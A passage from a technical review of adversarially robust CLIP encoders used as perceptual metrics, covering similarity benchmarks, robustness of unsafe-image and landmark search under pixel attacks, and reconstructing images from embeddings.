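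Several results fit this idea. DINOv2 scores lower than the older DINO on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues' ViT-B/32, pretrained on LAION-2B, scored 85.1%, while Fu and colleagues measured 87.6% for a ViT-B/32 pretrained on the smaller LAION-400M. Against the better baseline, the 6-point gain from FARE would shrink to 3.5 points. However, TeCoA raised ViT-L/14's NIGHTS score by 7.4 points while also slightly raising its ImageNet accuracy. Nobody has compared R-CLIP with an encoder weakened to the same degree in some other way, so this explanation remains open.

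The claim that the gain comes from a closer link to meaning has the weakest evidence. BAPPS patches contain little meaning, yet most of the encoders gained more on BAPPS than on NIGHTS. The BAPPS gains also varied by image type. With FARE, ConvNeXt-B gained 10.5 points on colourised images and 9.5 on deblurred ones, but only 1.8 on generated video frames and 0.8 on traditional distortions.

A third dataset, THINGS, tests meaning more directly. People chose the odd one out from photographs of three different objects, and a model's score is how often it makes the same choice. Guessing would give 33%. Ordinary ConvNeXt-B scored 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%. Robust training brought little or no improvement in judging which kinds of object belong together.

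More likely, robust training gives visible appearance, including colour, more weight in the cosine similarity. Tuning on human judgments has a similar effect. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim was more sensitive to colour than the ordinary DINO and CLIP embeddings, and that tuning on NIGHTS improved most models on BAPPS but worsened them on THINGS. If robust training and tuning have partly the same effect, that would also explain why tuned CLIP and tuned R-CLIP score about the same on NIGHTS.

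LipSim offers some independent support. Before it was tuned on NIGHTS, it scored 74.2% on BAPPS, compared with 73.1% for DreamSim, the model it was trained to imitate. Ghazanfari and colleagues limited the network's sensitivity through its architecture, without adversarial training. They also varied the brightness and colour of the training images, so the gain may not come from the architecture alone, and LipSim scored almost 10 points below DreamSim on NIGHTS. Still, the BAPPS result suggests that making an encoder less sensitive to small changes can be enough to improve how well it measures low-level similarity.

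### Where R-CLIP falls short

Even the best R-CLIP model is right on only 30.2% of BAPPS trials under the ℓ∞ attack, less than the 50% that random guessing gives without an attack. This is probably because both candidates are versions of the same small patch, so their distances from the reference are often close and a slight change can reverse the order. Consistent with this, the untuned R-CLIP-T with ConvNeXt-B scored 45.2% under attack on distortions made by neural networks, but only 11.3% on generated video frames and 13.6% on deblurred images, where the differences between real outputs can be very subtle.

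The robust ViT-L/14 models did worse on NIGHTS than the smaller robust CLIPs, with both FARE and TeCoA. Size may not be the only cause, because the ViT-L/14 came from OpenAI, while the smaller models were pretrained on LAION-2B. But Fu and colleagues also found that ViT-L/14 scored 1 to 2 points below ViT-B/32 within each family.

Among the robust CLIPs, ConvNeXt-B leads only under the ℓ∞ attack on NIGHTS. The ViT-B/32 versions are more robust under the ℓ2 attack on NIGHTS and under both attacks on BAPPS. The baseline score for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B may be slightly too low, because the model was trained on 256×256 images and Croce and colleagues tested it at 224×224. That could slightly exaggerate the benefit of robust training for this encoder, but it can't explain the similar gains of the Vision Transformers.

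Tuning on NIGHTS can make a metric too specialised. On THINGS, the tuned DreamSim ensemble scored 47.5%, and LipSim fell from 43.6% to 38.5% in the version tuned to be most robust. R-CLIP-T, by contrast, rose from 48.1% to 49.9% when tuned with LoRA, though it fell slightly when only a small network on top was trained. The untuned R-CLIP-F scored highest of all the metrics tested, at 51.2%, so it is the safer choice when the task may involve kinds of similarity that NIGHTS doesn't cover.

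### One score or many

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) question whether a single similarity score is enough. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, they argue that judgements of similarity often depend on what the viewer is asked to compare. One picture of a cow statue may match a second in colour and a third in pose. NIGHTS largely avoids this problem by keeping only the triplets on which everyone agreed.

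Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgments on some 24,000 image triplets by asking people to pick the odd one out in a stated aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. They found that even the strongest language models that accept images often gave different answers from people. They then fine-tuned such a model to make TPIPS, a metric that takes two images and a text naming the aspect to compare.

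R-CLIP has no such control, so it can't separate a match in colour from a match in pose. It is far more resistant to attack than DreamSim, R-LPIPS and LipSim on NIGHTS. It also takes little compute to use on large collections, because it embeds each image once and then only compares vectors. The most accurate version of TPIPS has to process every pair of images together, although Wang and colleagues also built a version that embeds images separately for faster searching.

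## Finding similar and unsafe images under attack

A perceptual metric can be used to search a collection of images as well as to compare two. The search system embeds each image in a reference pool once and stores the embeddings. It then embeds a new image, the query, computes its cosine similarity with every stored embedding, and returns the most similar image, called the nearest neighbour. If the pool images are labelled, the query can take its neighbour's label, which makes the metric a classifier with no further training. A filter built this way blocks a query whose cosine similarity is 0.71 with the closest unsafe image in the pool and 0.66 with the closest safe one. To get the query through, an attacker only has to alter it enough that its nearest neighbour is a safe image.

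According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a Stanford study looked for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to 5.8 billion captioned web images, partly by analysing the nearest neighbours of image embeddings. Image search can also recover a picture's record of its origin. Publishers can attach a signed record to an image file, but resizing or re-encoding the file often destroys it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that a platform can then find the record again by looking the picture up in a registry.

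*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes people who want such searches to fail, such as a user who re-uploads harmful content that a platform has removed, or one who alters a copyrighted picture to avoid detection. Ordinary encoders offer almost no protection against such evasion. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew the encoder could hide all 100 registered images by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, whether the encoder was CLIP, DINOv2 or either of two built specifically to find copies.

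Other groups have used adversarial training against these attacks. *ARIA* (2022) applied it to encoders used to trace images to their source, and *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) fine-tuned an image hash called DinoHash with a loss much like FARE's. Croce and colleagues tested whether R-CLIP, which was not trained for search, resists these attacks.

### Detecting unsafe images

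For their main test, Croce and colleagues built a pool of 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images from a public dataset. The suggestive class served as a buffer for images the metric could not place clearly. The queries were other images from the neutral (safe) and pornographic (unsafe) classes.

The attacker could use the encoder's gradients but did not know the reference pool. Croce and colleagues consider this realistic because many search systems use public encoders with private reference images. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, twice the limit used to train R-CLIP, to move the query's embedding towards those of a few images from the other class.

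The table gives percentages of queries. The CLIP and R-CLIP models use ConvNeXt-B, and "tuned" again means tuned on the human similarity judgments in NIGHTS. Where the figures for attacked images don't add up to 100, the rest fell into the buffer class.

| Metric | Unsafe, clean: detected | Unsafe, attacked: detected | Unsafe, attacked: passed as safe | Safe, clean: correct | Safe, attacked: correct | Safe, attacked: flagged as unsafe |
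|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 1.0 | 89.2 |
| DreamSim ensemble, tuned | 95.6 | 5.4 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 96.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 55.0 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 65.8 | 26.2 | 50.2 | 69.2 | 35.0 | 49.8 |
| R-DINO-F | 84.4 | 67.1 | 26.9 | 80.2 | 54.6 | 36.7 |
| R-CLIP-F | 92.2 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 88.6 | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| R-CLIP-T | 79.0 | 70.4 | 8.2 | 74.2 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
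| CLIP, tuned | 76.2 | 6.5 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 0.6 | 74.6 |
| R-CLIP-F, tuned | 85.0 | 78.8 | 9.0 | 78.4 | 57.1 | 21.2 |
| R-CLIP-T, tuned | 80.0 | 65.6 | 4.8 | 80.2 | 53.1 | 21.9 |

On clean images, R-CLIP-F did about as well as ordinary CLIP. Under attack, it still detected 75.0% of the unsafe images, while CLIP and DreamSim detected about 5%. But R-CLIP-F classified nearly one in five attacked images as safe, so someone uploading many images would still get some through.

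R-CLIP-F did worse on attacked safe images, getting only half of them right and flagging a third as unsafe. Croce and colleagues worry more about unsafe images that escape detection, but an attacker could use false alarms to get harmless images removed or to overload human moderators.

The R-CLIP-T results suggest that the attack was far from the strongest possible. This model passed 9.8% of unsafe images as safe without an attack, but only 8.2% with it, whereas the strongest attack would do at least as well as leaving the image unchanged. Moving the query towards a few safe images is therefore an unreliable way to change its nearest neighbour in an unknown pool, and R-CLIP-F's 75.0% may also be too optimistic.

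### Combining R-CLIP with the LAION detector

LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, trained a small network on 240,000 images to detect unsafe images from the embeddings of an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14. For the stricter of two new versions of the collection, LAION (2024) removed images to which this detector gave an unsafe score above 0.45, about 176 million or 3% of the total. It also removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material by matching them against lists from expert organisations, and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough to find such material.

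An attacker who could fool the detector might get unsafe images into a future dataset. Croce and colleagues compared the detector with nearest-neighbour detection, this time without the buffer class. The attacker had access to the CLIP encoder but not the detector's final network. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Detector | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
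|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbour | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| R-CLIP-F, nearest neighbour | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION detector and R-CLIP-F combined | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The combined system rejects an image if either detector flags it. To estimate its robustness, Croce and colleagues attacked the two detectors separately and counted a failure when both missed the versions altered to fool them. A real attacker would need a single altered image that fools both, so 91.0% is a cautious estimate of robustness to this kind of attack.

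The LAION detector's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, which would leave only R-CLIP-F's 82.8%.

The combination also produces many more false alarms. It rejects 10.4% of clean safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. If these rates held for a collection of 5.5 billion images, the combination would discard more than 450 million additional harmless ones. Under attack, it classifies only 9.3% of safe images correctly, because the attacker needs to trigger just one of the two detectors.

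### Weapons and landmarks

A smaller test simulated the removal of dangerous objects from a dataset. The unsafe queries were ImageNet photographs of guns, and the safe ones showed animals and everyday objects. The reference pools held 500 Flickr images of each kind. R-CLIP-F detected 98.0% of the gun images, and 92.4% under an attack at 8/255. Ordinary CLIP fell from 99.1% to 9.9%, and DreamSim from 98.2% to 19.5%. R-CLIP-F also correctly classified 85.8% of the unattacked safe images, compared with 83.6% for CLIP. The queries came from the ImageNet training set, which Croce and colleagues had also used to make R-CLIP robust, so R-CLIP-F's 92.4% may be higher than it would be on new photographs.

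Landmark retrieval is a harder task because the system has to find all the pictures of one particular building. The revisited Oxford and Paris datasets each have 70 queries, with pools of about 5,000 and 6,300 images. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when correct images rank near the top. If a query has two correct images and the system ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, which averages to 75%. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries.

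The attacker tried to move the query's embedding as far as possible from its original position, with a budget of 4/255. The datasets have medium and hard versions, and the table gives mAP in percent.

| Metric | Oxford medium, clean | Oxford medium, attacked | Paris medium, clean | Paris medium, attacked | Paris hard, clean | Paris hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
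| DreamSim ensemble, tuned | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 | 43.3 | 1.4 |
| LipSim, before its own tuning | 14.7 | 6.4 | 30.6 | 19.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| R-CLIP-F | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| R-CLIP-T | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| R-CLIP-F, tuned | 34.6 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| R-CLIP-T, tuned | 36.1 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

R-CLIP-F kept most of its accuracy under attack, while CLIP and DreamSim lost almost all of theirs. Croce and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on clean images as small. That fits the medium Oxford set, where R-CLIP-F scored 2.5 points below CLIP, but on Paris the gap was 10.5 points for the medium version and 14.8 for the hard one. Robust training therefore seems to remove some of the fine detail that distinguishes one building from another.

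*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy when searching for captions instead of images. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, ordinary CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 86.0% of images and the FARE model for 78.3%. An attack at 2/255 reduced these figures to 0.4% and 77.8%. FARE loses far more accuracy in zero-shot classification at the same budget, so this attack may have been weak.

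### Why FARE does better here

TeCoA did better in the 2AFC tests, but FARE is better at search on clean images. Croce and colleagues think this is because FARE preserves the original embeddings over a wider range of images, while TeCoA can blur distinctions that the ImageNet classes don't cover.

The size of the gap between the two methods fits this explanation. On gun images, which belong to ImageNet classes, R-CLIP-T detected 97.6% and R-CLIP-F 98.0%. On pornographic images, which are far from most of ImageNet, R-CLIP-T detected 79.0% and R-CLIP-F 92.2%, or 32.2% and 94.8% with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Classification results from another group also fit. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ordinary CLIP classified flower species with 65.4% accuracy. After fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet with a small perturbation budget, accuracy was 48.0% for the FARE version and 36.7% for the TeCoA version.

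The 2AFC tests would hardly reveal this weakness, because the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet all show the same kind of thing.

FARE's advantage is smaller under attack. On the medium landmark sets, R-CLIP-F led R-CLIP-T by 5 to 8 points on clean queries but by only about one point on attacked ones, a gap too small to be reliable with 70 queries. With ConvNeXt-B, R-CLIP-T also misclassified fewer attacked unsafe images as safe than R-CLIP-F did.

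Tuning on NIGHTS lowered clean detection of unsafe images from 92.2% to 85.0% for R-CLIP-F and from 91.6% to 76.2% for ordinary CLIP. Croce and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Nothing in the tuning preserves the distance between different kinds of things. R-CLIP-T, however, improved slightly in most of the clean tests, perhaps because it had already lost more of CLIP's original structure.

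Tuning had inconsistent effects under attack. It halved the share of unsafe images that R-CLIP-F classified as safe in the main test, but lowered its detection of attacked gun images from 92.4% to 68.4%. The untuned R-CLIP-F is therefore the better choice for search.

### Small pools and large collections

Croce and colleagues used a small pool of unsafe images because storing many on their servers would be problematic, and they expect a larger pool to improve detection. They tested each task at only one perturbation budget. The attacks changed only pixel values, so the results don't show how well R-CLIP works when someone crops, rotates or recolours a picture to hide it.

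When a system looks up copies in a large registry, most queries may have no true match. A nearest neighbour always exists, so the system needs a similarity threshold below which it reports no match. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the expected number of false matches per query is the size of the registry times the chance of a false match in a single comparison. With ten million images, keeping that number at 0.01 requires a chance of one in a billion per comparison. Croce and colleagues did not test R-CLIP under such strict conditions.

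A platform may not need a robust encoder to detect copies of known images. Sun and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and make imperceptible changes to each reference image before publication, so that later copies are harder to disguise. To compare a query with a reference image, their system adds random noise to both many times and takes the majority result. Across eight image-matching models, this cut the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6% to 11.8%.

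The method also guarantees a match for any change to the query with an ℓ2 length below about 0.3. This covers only very small changes, since an attack at 8/255 on a 224×224 image can reach a length of about 12. The method prepares each reference image before anyone can copy it, so it cannot help a filter recognise an unsafe picture that nobody has registered.

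## Reconstructing images from embeddings, with and without robust training

Image search converts pictures into embeddings and compares them. Reconstructing a picture from its embedding shows which images an encoder treats as the same. If the reconstruction is noise, the encoder gives a near-perfect similarity score to two images that look nothing alike. If it resembles the original picture, the score agrees with human judgment in at least that case.

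Croce and colleagues tried this with ordinary and robust encoders in two ways. Feature inversion looks for an image x̂ whose embedding matches that of a given image x. Text inversion looks for an image whose embedding matches that of a given text:

feature inversion: maximise cos(φ(x̂), φ(x)) over all images x̂,

text inversion: maximise cos(φ(x̂), t) over all images x̂.

Here φ is the image encoder and t is the text's embedding. In feature inversion, the optimiser receives φ(x) but never sees x itself.

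### Many images share an embedding

Many images besides the original solve the first problem perfectly, with a cosine of 1. Croce and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B turns the 150,528 values of an image into 640 numbers. The cosine ignores a vector's length, so a perfect match imposes only 639 conditions on the pixels. Around any image, there are at least 149,889 independent directions in which a small change leaves the cosine the same, to first order. The embedding leaves most of the image undetermined, so the result depends on which matching image the optimiser reaches.

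(The ratio of 235 to 1 somewhat overstates the compression. An embedding value normally takes 32 bits and a pixel value takes 8, so in storage the ratio is about 59 to 1.)

Croce and colleagues' procedure is very simple:

1. Start with a grey image, with every value at 0.5, and add random noise of at most 8/255.
2. Take 500 steps of APGD, the attack they also used to test robustness, to raise the cosine.
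3. Keep the image within an ℓ2 distance of 100 of the starting image throughout, with all pixel values between 0 and 1.

At each step, the optimiser scores one unaltered view of the image, with no image generator and no penalty for rough textures. The only constraint is the radius of 100, which is loose, at about 16 times the length of the largest perturbation in R-CLIP's training. It allows a root-mean-square change of 0.26 per pixel value. An image made only of the values 0 and 1 would lie 194 away from grey, so the limit mainly prevents extreme contrast.

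Apart from the grey start and the large radius, this is an ordinary adversarial attack.

### What comes back from an image's embedding

With ordinary CLIP, the reconstructed image's embedding has an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original's, but the image looks like noise. With R-CLIP, the optimiser recovers the subject, its colours and the layout of the scene, and sometimes details as small as lettering. Croce and colleagues found the R-CLIP-T images slightly sharper than the R-CLIP-F ones. R-DINO-F reconstructions also show features of the original, but these are often broken up into squares, probably because the model's Vision Transformer cuts images into patches.

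The difference makes sense because, in an ordinary encoder, faint patterns spread over many pixels change the embedding fastest, so the optimiser uses those. Robust training makes the encoder much less sensitive to these patterns, so the optimiser has to make large, visible changes instead. But the training covered only small changes to ImageNet photographs, so it does not guarantee that the method will work when a grey image moves a distance of 100. The method's success is an experimental finding. Engstrom and colleagues had found the same with robust classifiers.

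Croce and colleagues also repeated the reconstructions with different random noise in the starting image. The results differed mainly by small shifts and left-right flips. They conclude that R-CLIP captures the content of an image and ignores other aspects, as people do. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because all the starting images were almost the same grey and the optimiser may have found only a small part of the set of matching images. Starting from unrelated photographs, as Engstrom and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

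### Scoring the reconstructions with other models

To quantify the difference, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 MS-COCO images with each of five encoders. They used all five to measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each original and its reconstruction. The CLIP encoders are ConvNeXts and the DINO encoders are Vision Transformers.

| Encoder used to reconstruct | Scored by CLIP | Scored by R-CLIP-T | Scored by R-CLIP-F | Scored by DINO | Scored by R-DINO-F |
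|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| R-CLIP-T | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| R-CLIP-F | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| R-DINO-F | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

For every encoder, the reconstructions score 0.99 or 1.00 when evaluated by that same encoder. The optimiser spent 500 steps raising this score, so a high value shows only that the optimisation worked, which it did equally well when the result was noise.

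DINO's scores are the most useful for judging CLIP's reconstructions because DINO has a different architecture from the CLIP models and was trained on images without captions. It gave ordinary CLIP's reconstructions an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.49 for R-CLIP-T's and 0.43 for R-CLIP-F's. Ordinary CLIP likewise gave R-DINO-F's reconstructions a higher score (0.52) than ordinary DINO's (0.26). The two R-CLIP models scored each other's reconstructions at 0.94 and 0.96, but this is weaker evidence because both started from the same CLIP.

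Scores from different judges are not comparable. R-CLIP-T gives high scores even to poor matches, such as 0.64 for ordinary CLIP's noise. The table also lacks a baseline, such as the score for two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to say how good a DINO score of 0.49 is. The ranking of the two R-CLIP models also depends on the judge. Both DINO models score R-CLIP-T's reconstructions higher, while ordinary CLIP scores R-CLIP-F's higher, perhaps because FARE keeps R-CLIP-F's embeddings closer to those of the original CLIP.

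### From a text to a picture

Text inversion starts from the same grey image and runs for the same 500 steps. Ordinary CLIP again produces mostly noise, while R-CLIP produces pictures with clearly recognisable features described in the text, including famous paintings and public figures.

Croce and colleagues describe these people and paintings as memorised during CLIP's original training. At least for R-CLIP-F, the knowledge must come from that training, because FARE fine-tunes on photographs without any text, so the encoder cannot have learned the names from it. The pictures show memorisation in the sense that the encoder links a name to a characteristic look. Showing that it stored a particular training image would require comparing the pictures with the training data.

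Text inversion gives less realistic images than feature inversion. Croce and colleagues suspect the main reason is CLIP's modality gap, in which images and texts occupy two separate regions of the embedding space even though training is meant to bring matching pairs together.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why training leaves this gap. The contrastive loss only requires each image to be closer to its own caption than to the others, so it can fall almost to zero while all the images stay some distance from all the texts. Before training, the two encoders place their outputs in two tight, separate clusters. Chowers and colleagues prove that training begins by flattening each cluster along the line that joins them.

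Suppose all images then have the same position a on that line and all texts have the same position b. The loss pulls a text towards its own image in proportion to a − b, and pushes it away from the images in general in proportion to a − b times a sum of weights. Once the images and texts pair off evenly, the weights add up to 1, so the pull and push cancel and the loss no longer moves the clusters together. The proof is simplified because it treats embeddings as points that can move freely, whereas in a real CLIP they are the outputs of a network.

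The gap could harm text inversion. In feature inversion, the target is the embedding of a real photograph, so at least one natural image reaches a cosine of 1. In text inversion, natural images score far lower, with even well-matched pairs reaching only about 0.3 in ordinary CLIP. An optimiser that continues past the score of the best photograph has to move towards images that no longer look natural. *Cross the Gap* (2025) shows that such a search doesn't even need a picture, since it carries text embeddings over to the image side by optimising patch vectors inside a Vision Transformer, and these correspond to no existing image.

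Croce and colleagues did not test whether the gap is responsible, which they could have done by moving the text embeddings towards the average image embedding before inverting them. Another, simpler explanation is that a short text does not specify the pose, lighting or background, while an image's embedding holds some information about each.

### Ordinary CLIP can also produce pictures

Several groups have obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP by adding an image prior to the search, meaning anything that steers it towards natural-looking images. Without one, robust training seems to determine whether the search produces a picture or noise.

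Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, combined several such priors. At each step, they randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured many copies of the image, added noise to some, and optimised all the copies together. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Over 3,400 steps, the image grew from 64×64 pixels to 128×128 after step 900 and 224×224 after step 1,800. The results included a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals, and actors whom the researchers found completely recognisable, so inversion can make memorised people visible without a robust encoder.

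These inversions also exposed unwanted associations in CLIP. For one actress's name, a safety filter flagged 94 of 100 images from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as unsafe, compared with 43 from the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. For "A successful student in university", another CLIP model classified 98% of the images as showing a man. These percentages probably exaggerate the underlying bias. Inversion optimises for the highest score, so if images of men score even slightly higher, almost every run can end with a man. Kazemi and colleagues caution that these behaviours need not appear when CLIP is used in other ways.

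Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used a different prior. They wrote the change to a grey image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224, enlarged each layer to full size, and optimised all the layers at once. For a prompt asking for a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, they added one ingredient at a time:

- **Full-resolution pixels only:** complete noise.
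- **With random pixel noise at each step:** a glimpse of structure in a noisy pattern.
- **With random shifts as well:** recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings.
- **With all the resolutions as well:** a clear picture.

The extra layers change how fast the optimiser moves in different directions, but not which images it can reach, since the 224×224 layer alone can express any picture. If we assume for simplicity that each value in the 7×7 layer fills a block of 32×32 pixels, the gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients at all 1,024 pixels. When those gradients are equal, one step changes the whole block 1,024 times as much as it would change a single pixel with the same gradient. Gradients that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel cancel, so the value doesn't change. Large shapes therefore form quickly, while the fine patterns typical of adversarial attacks get no such boost.

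*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, by Fort and Whitaker, also applies this method to feature inversion. Each reconstruction takes 100 steps of plain gradient descent, and each step uses 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels. The reconstructions keep the main objects, layout, colours and artistic style, while fine details vary from run to run. Fort and Whitaker stress that the embedding contains only 512 numbers. But they generally optimised against three CLIP models at once, and if they did so here, the reconstruction drew on 1,536 numbers. They report that a single model is enough and that using three improves quality only slightly.

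The generated images also resemble natural ones in that their power falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, so they contain much less fine detail than noise. This is weak evidence of realism, because a method that favours coarse layers would tend to produce such a spectrum whatever the picture showed.

Later work has extended the approach. In *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) generate and reconstruct images from a frozen CLIP. They represent the image with a small neural network that fills in coarse structure before fine detail, rotate the text and image embeddings into better alignment, and add a loss that keeps the output close to the statistics of natural images. *Discriminative Score Function* (2026) goes further by starting from noise with no target. With unmodified networks, it obtains object-like patterns from a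 classifier, scene-like images from an object detector and broad natural-image structure from DINO.

However, an image prior does not always work. *Readout Representation* (2025) used a deep image prior, in which an untrained convolutional network generates the image and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the results were unstable, and the images were often a single flat colour. Fort and Whitaker likewise found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

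A prior also cannot supply the content of the picture. Kazemi and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 architecture and found that those trained on 12 or 15 million captioned images produced much poorer pictures than one trained on 400 million. The datasets differ in more than size, but the search method was the same, so the difference in picture quality must come from what the encoders had learned.

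### What robust training adds

Croce and colleagues have two replies to the work on augmented views. First, they ran text inversion for 1,000 steps, using 32 views of the image at each step, each with its own colour changes, shifts and missing patches. Ordinary CLIP now gave recognisable pictures, but R-CLIP's were better and had far less fine-grained noise. This is again a judgment by eye, based on a few prompts.

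The second reply is that averaging over many views no longer inverts the metric people use in practice, which compares one view of each image. This matters for studying how the metric behaves, because ordinary CLIP gives some noise a cosine of 0.99 and a search with augmented views hides that weakness. It matters much less for studying what CLIP has learned about pandas or actors, since all the information about them still comes from the encoder.

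Augmented views also provide some robustness. Averaging over noisy copies is a form of randomized smoothing, which Kaur and colleagues used to get readable gradients from classifiers. The encoder itself stays fragile, but the averaged score that the optimiser maximises is less sensitive to small changes. Random shifts similarly make the score less sensitive to patterns that work only at an exact position. The multi-resolution layers leave the score unchanged and affect only the path the optimiser takes.

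The published examples can be summarised as follows:

| Search method | Ordinary CLIP | R-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One view, pixels changed directly | noise | recognisable pictures |
| Many augmented views | recognisable, with much fine noise | clearer, with less fine noise |
| All resolutions, with noise and shifts | coherent pictures | not compared |

The first row is the best evidence for robust training, because the search contains almost no image prior and only the encoder differs. The second row suggests that robustness and augmented views each help. Ganz and Elad's measurements with CLIPAG support this, since augmented views improved the pictures from an already robust encoder. The third row lacks the needed comparison, so it is unclear how much robust training still contributes once the search has a strong prior.

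Readable pictures are also poor evidence that a model is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized the opposite, that a model whose adversarial attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. They built a classifier that receives each image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its inner layers. Attacks on this classifier that started from a grey image produced clear pictures of the target class, while attacks on the adversarially trained classifier that led the CIFAR-100 ranking at the time produced only suggestive patterns.

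Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on R-CLIP, then tested the new classifier with stronger attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained classifier's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 43%, so the model with the clearer pictures was much less robust. Evidence of R-CLIP's robustness therefore has to come from direct attacks, such as those on NIGHTS, rather than from its reconstructions.

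### How much of an image an embedding contains

The result of inversion by optimisation depends both on how much of the image the embedding preserves and on whether the encoder's gradients can guide the optimisation to that image. A decoder trained on pairs of images and embeddings helps to separate these factors, because it learns to reconstruct the image from its embedding without gradients from the encoder.

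Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that a decoder trained to minimise pixel error returns roughly the average of all the images with the same features, which is blurred wherever they differ. A generative decoder instead picks one plausible image and invents the missing detail, which can look right but differ from the original. With one existing decoder, taking five generation steps instead of one improved the LPIPS distance to the original for SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of CLIP's type, from 0.213 to 0.199, but made the match between individual pixels slightly worse.

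*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used a diffusion model to reconstruct 100 ImageNet images from the output of an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32. The reconstructions were far from exact, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers still found images much easier to reconstruct from CLIP than from an image classifier at the same depth, and suggested that CLIP keeps more of the image because it has to serve many tasks.

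Some impressive reconstructions start from much more information than one embedding. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) points out that the patch vectors of a base-size CLIP form a 14×14 grid with 768 numbers at each position. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as there are pixel values in the image. Croce and colleagues reconstructed images from only 640 numbers, which is a different task.

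Ordinary CLIP features therefore do not safely hide a picture, even though trying to invert them by simple optimisation produces noise. *TrustCLIP* (2026) warns that someone who intercepts features sent from a phone or a hospital could use a generative model to reconstruct faces, homes or medical images. It proposes an extra layer, trained against such a model, that makes the features harder to invert. Robust encoders could make the attack easier, since 500 gradient steps on a public robust encoder can recover a recognisable picture without a trained decoder. The same seems to hold for language, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that robust text encoders make it easier to recover a text from its embedding.

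## Making the text encoder robust (LEAF)

The robust CLIP models described so far all keep an ordinary text encoder, so an attacker can change the text instead of the image. This matters for systems built on CLIP that take typed text, such as image search engines and image generators. *Robustness in Both Domains* adapts FARE to text with a method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). The paper also tests whether robust training makes text easier to recover from its embedding, as it does for images.

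### Counting edits

Text attacks change whole characters or words, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can be raised by 4/255. The budget, k, limits how many changes an attacker can make. LEAF measures changes by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "horse" and "h0rse" are one edit apart.

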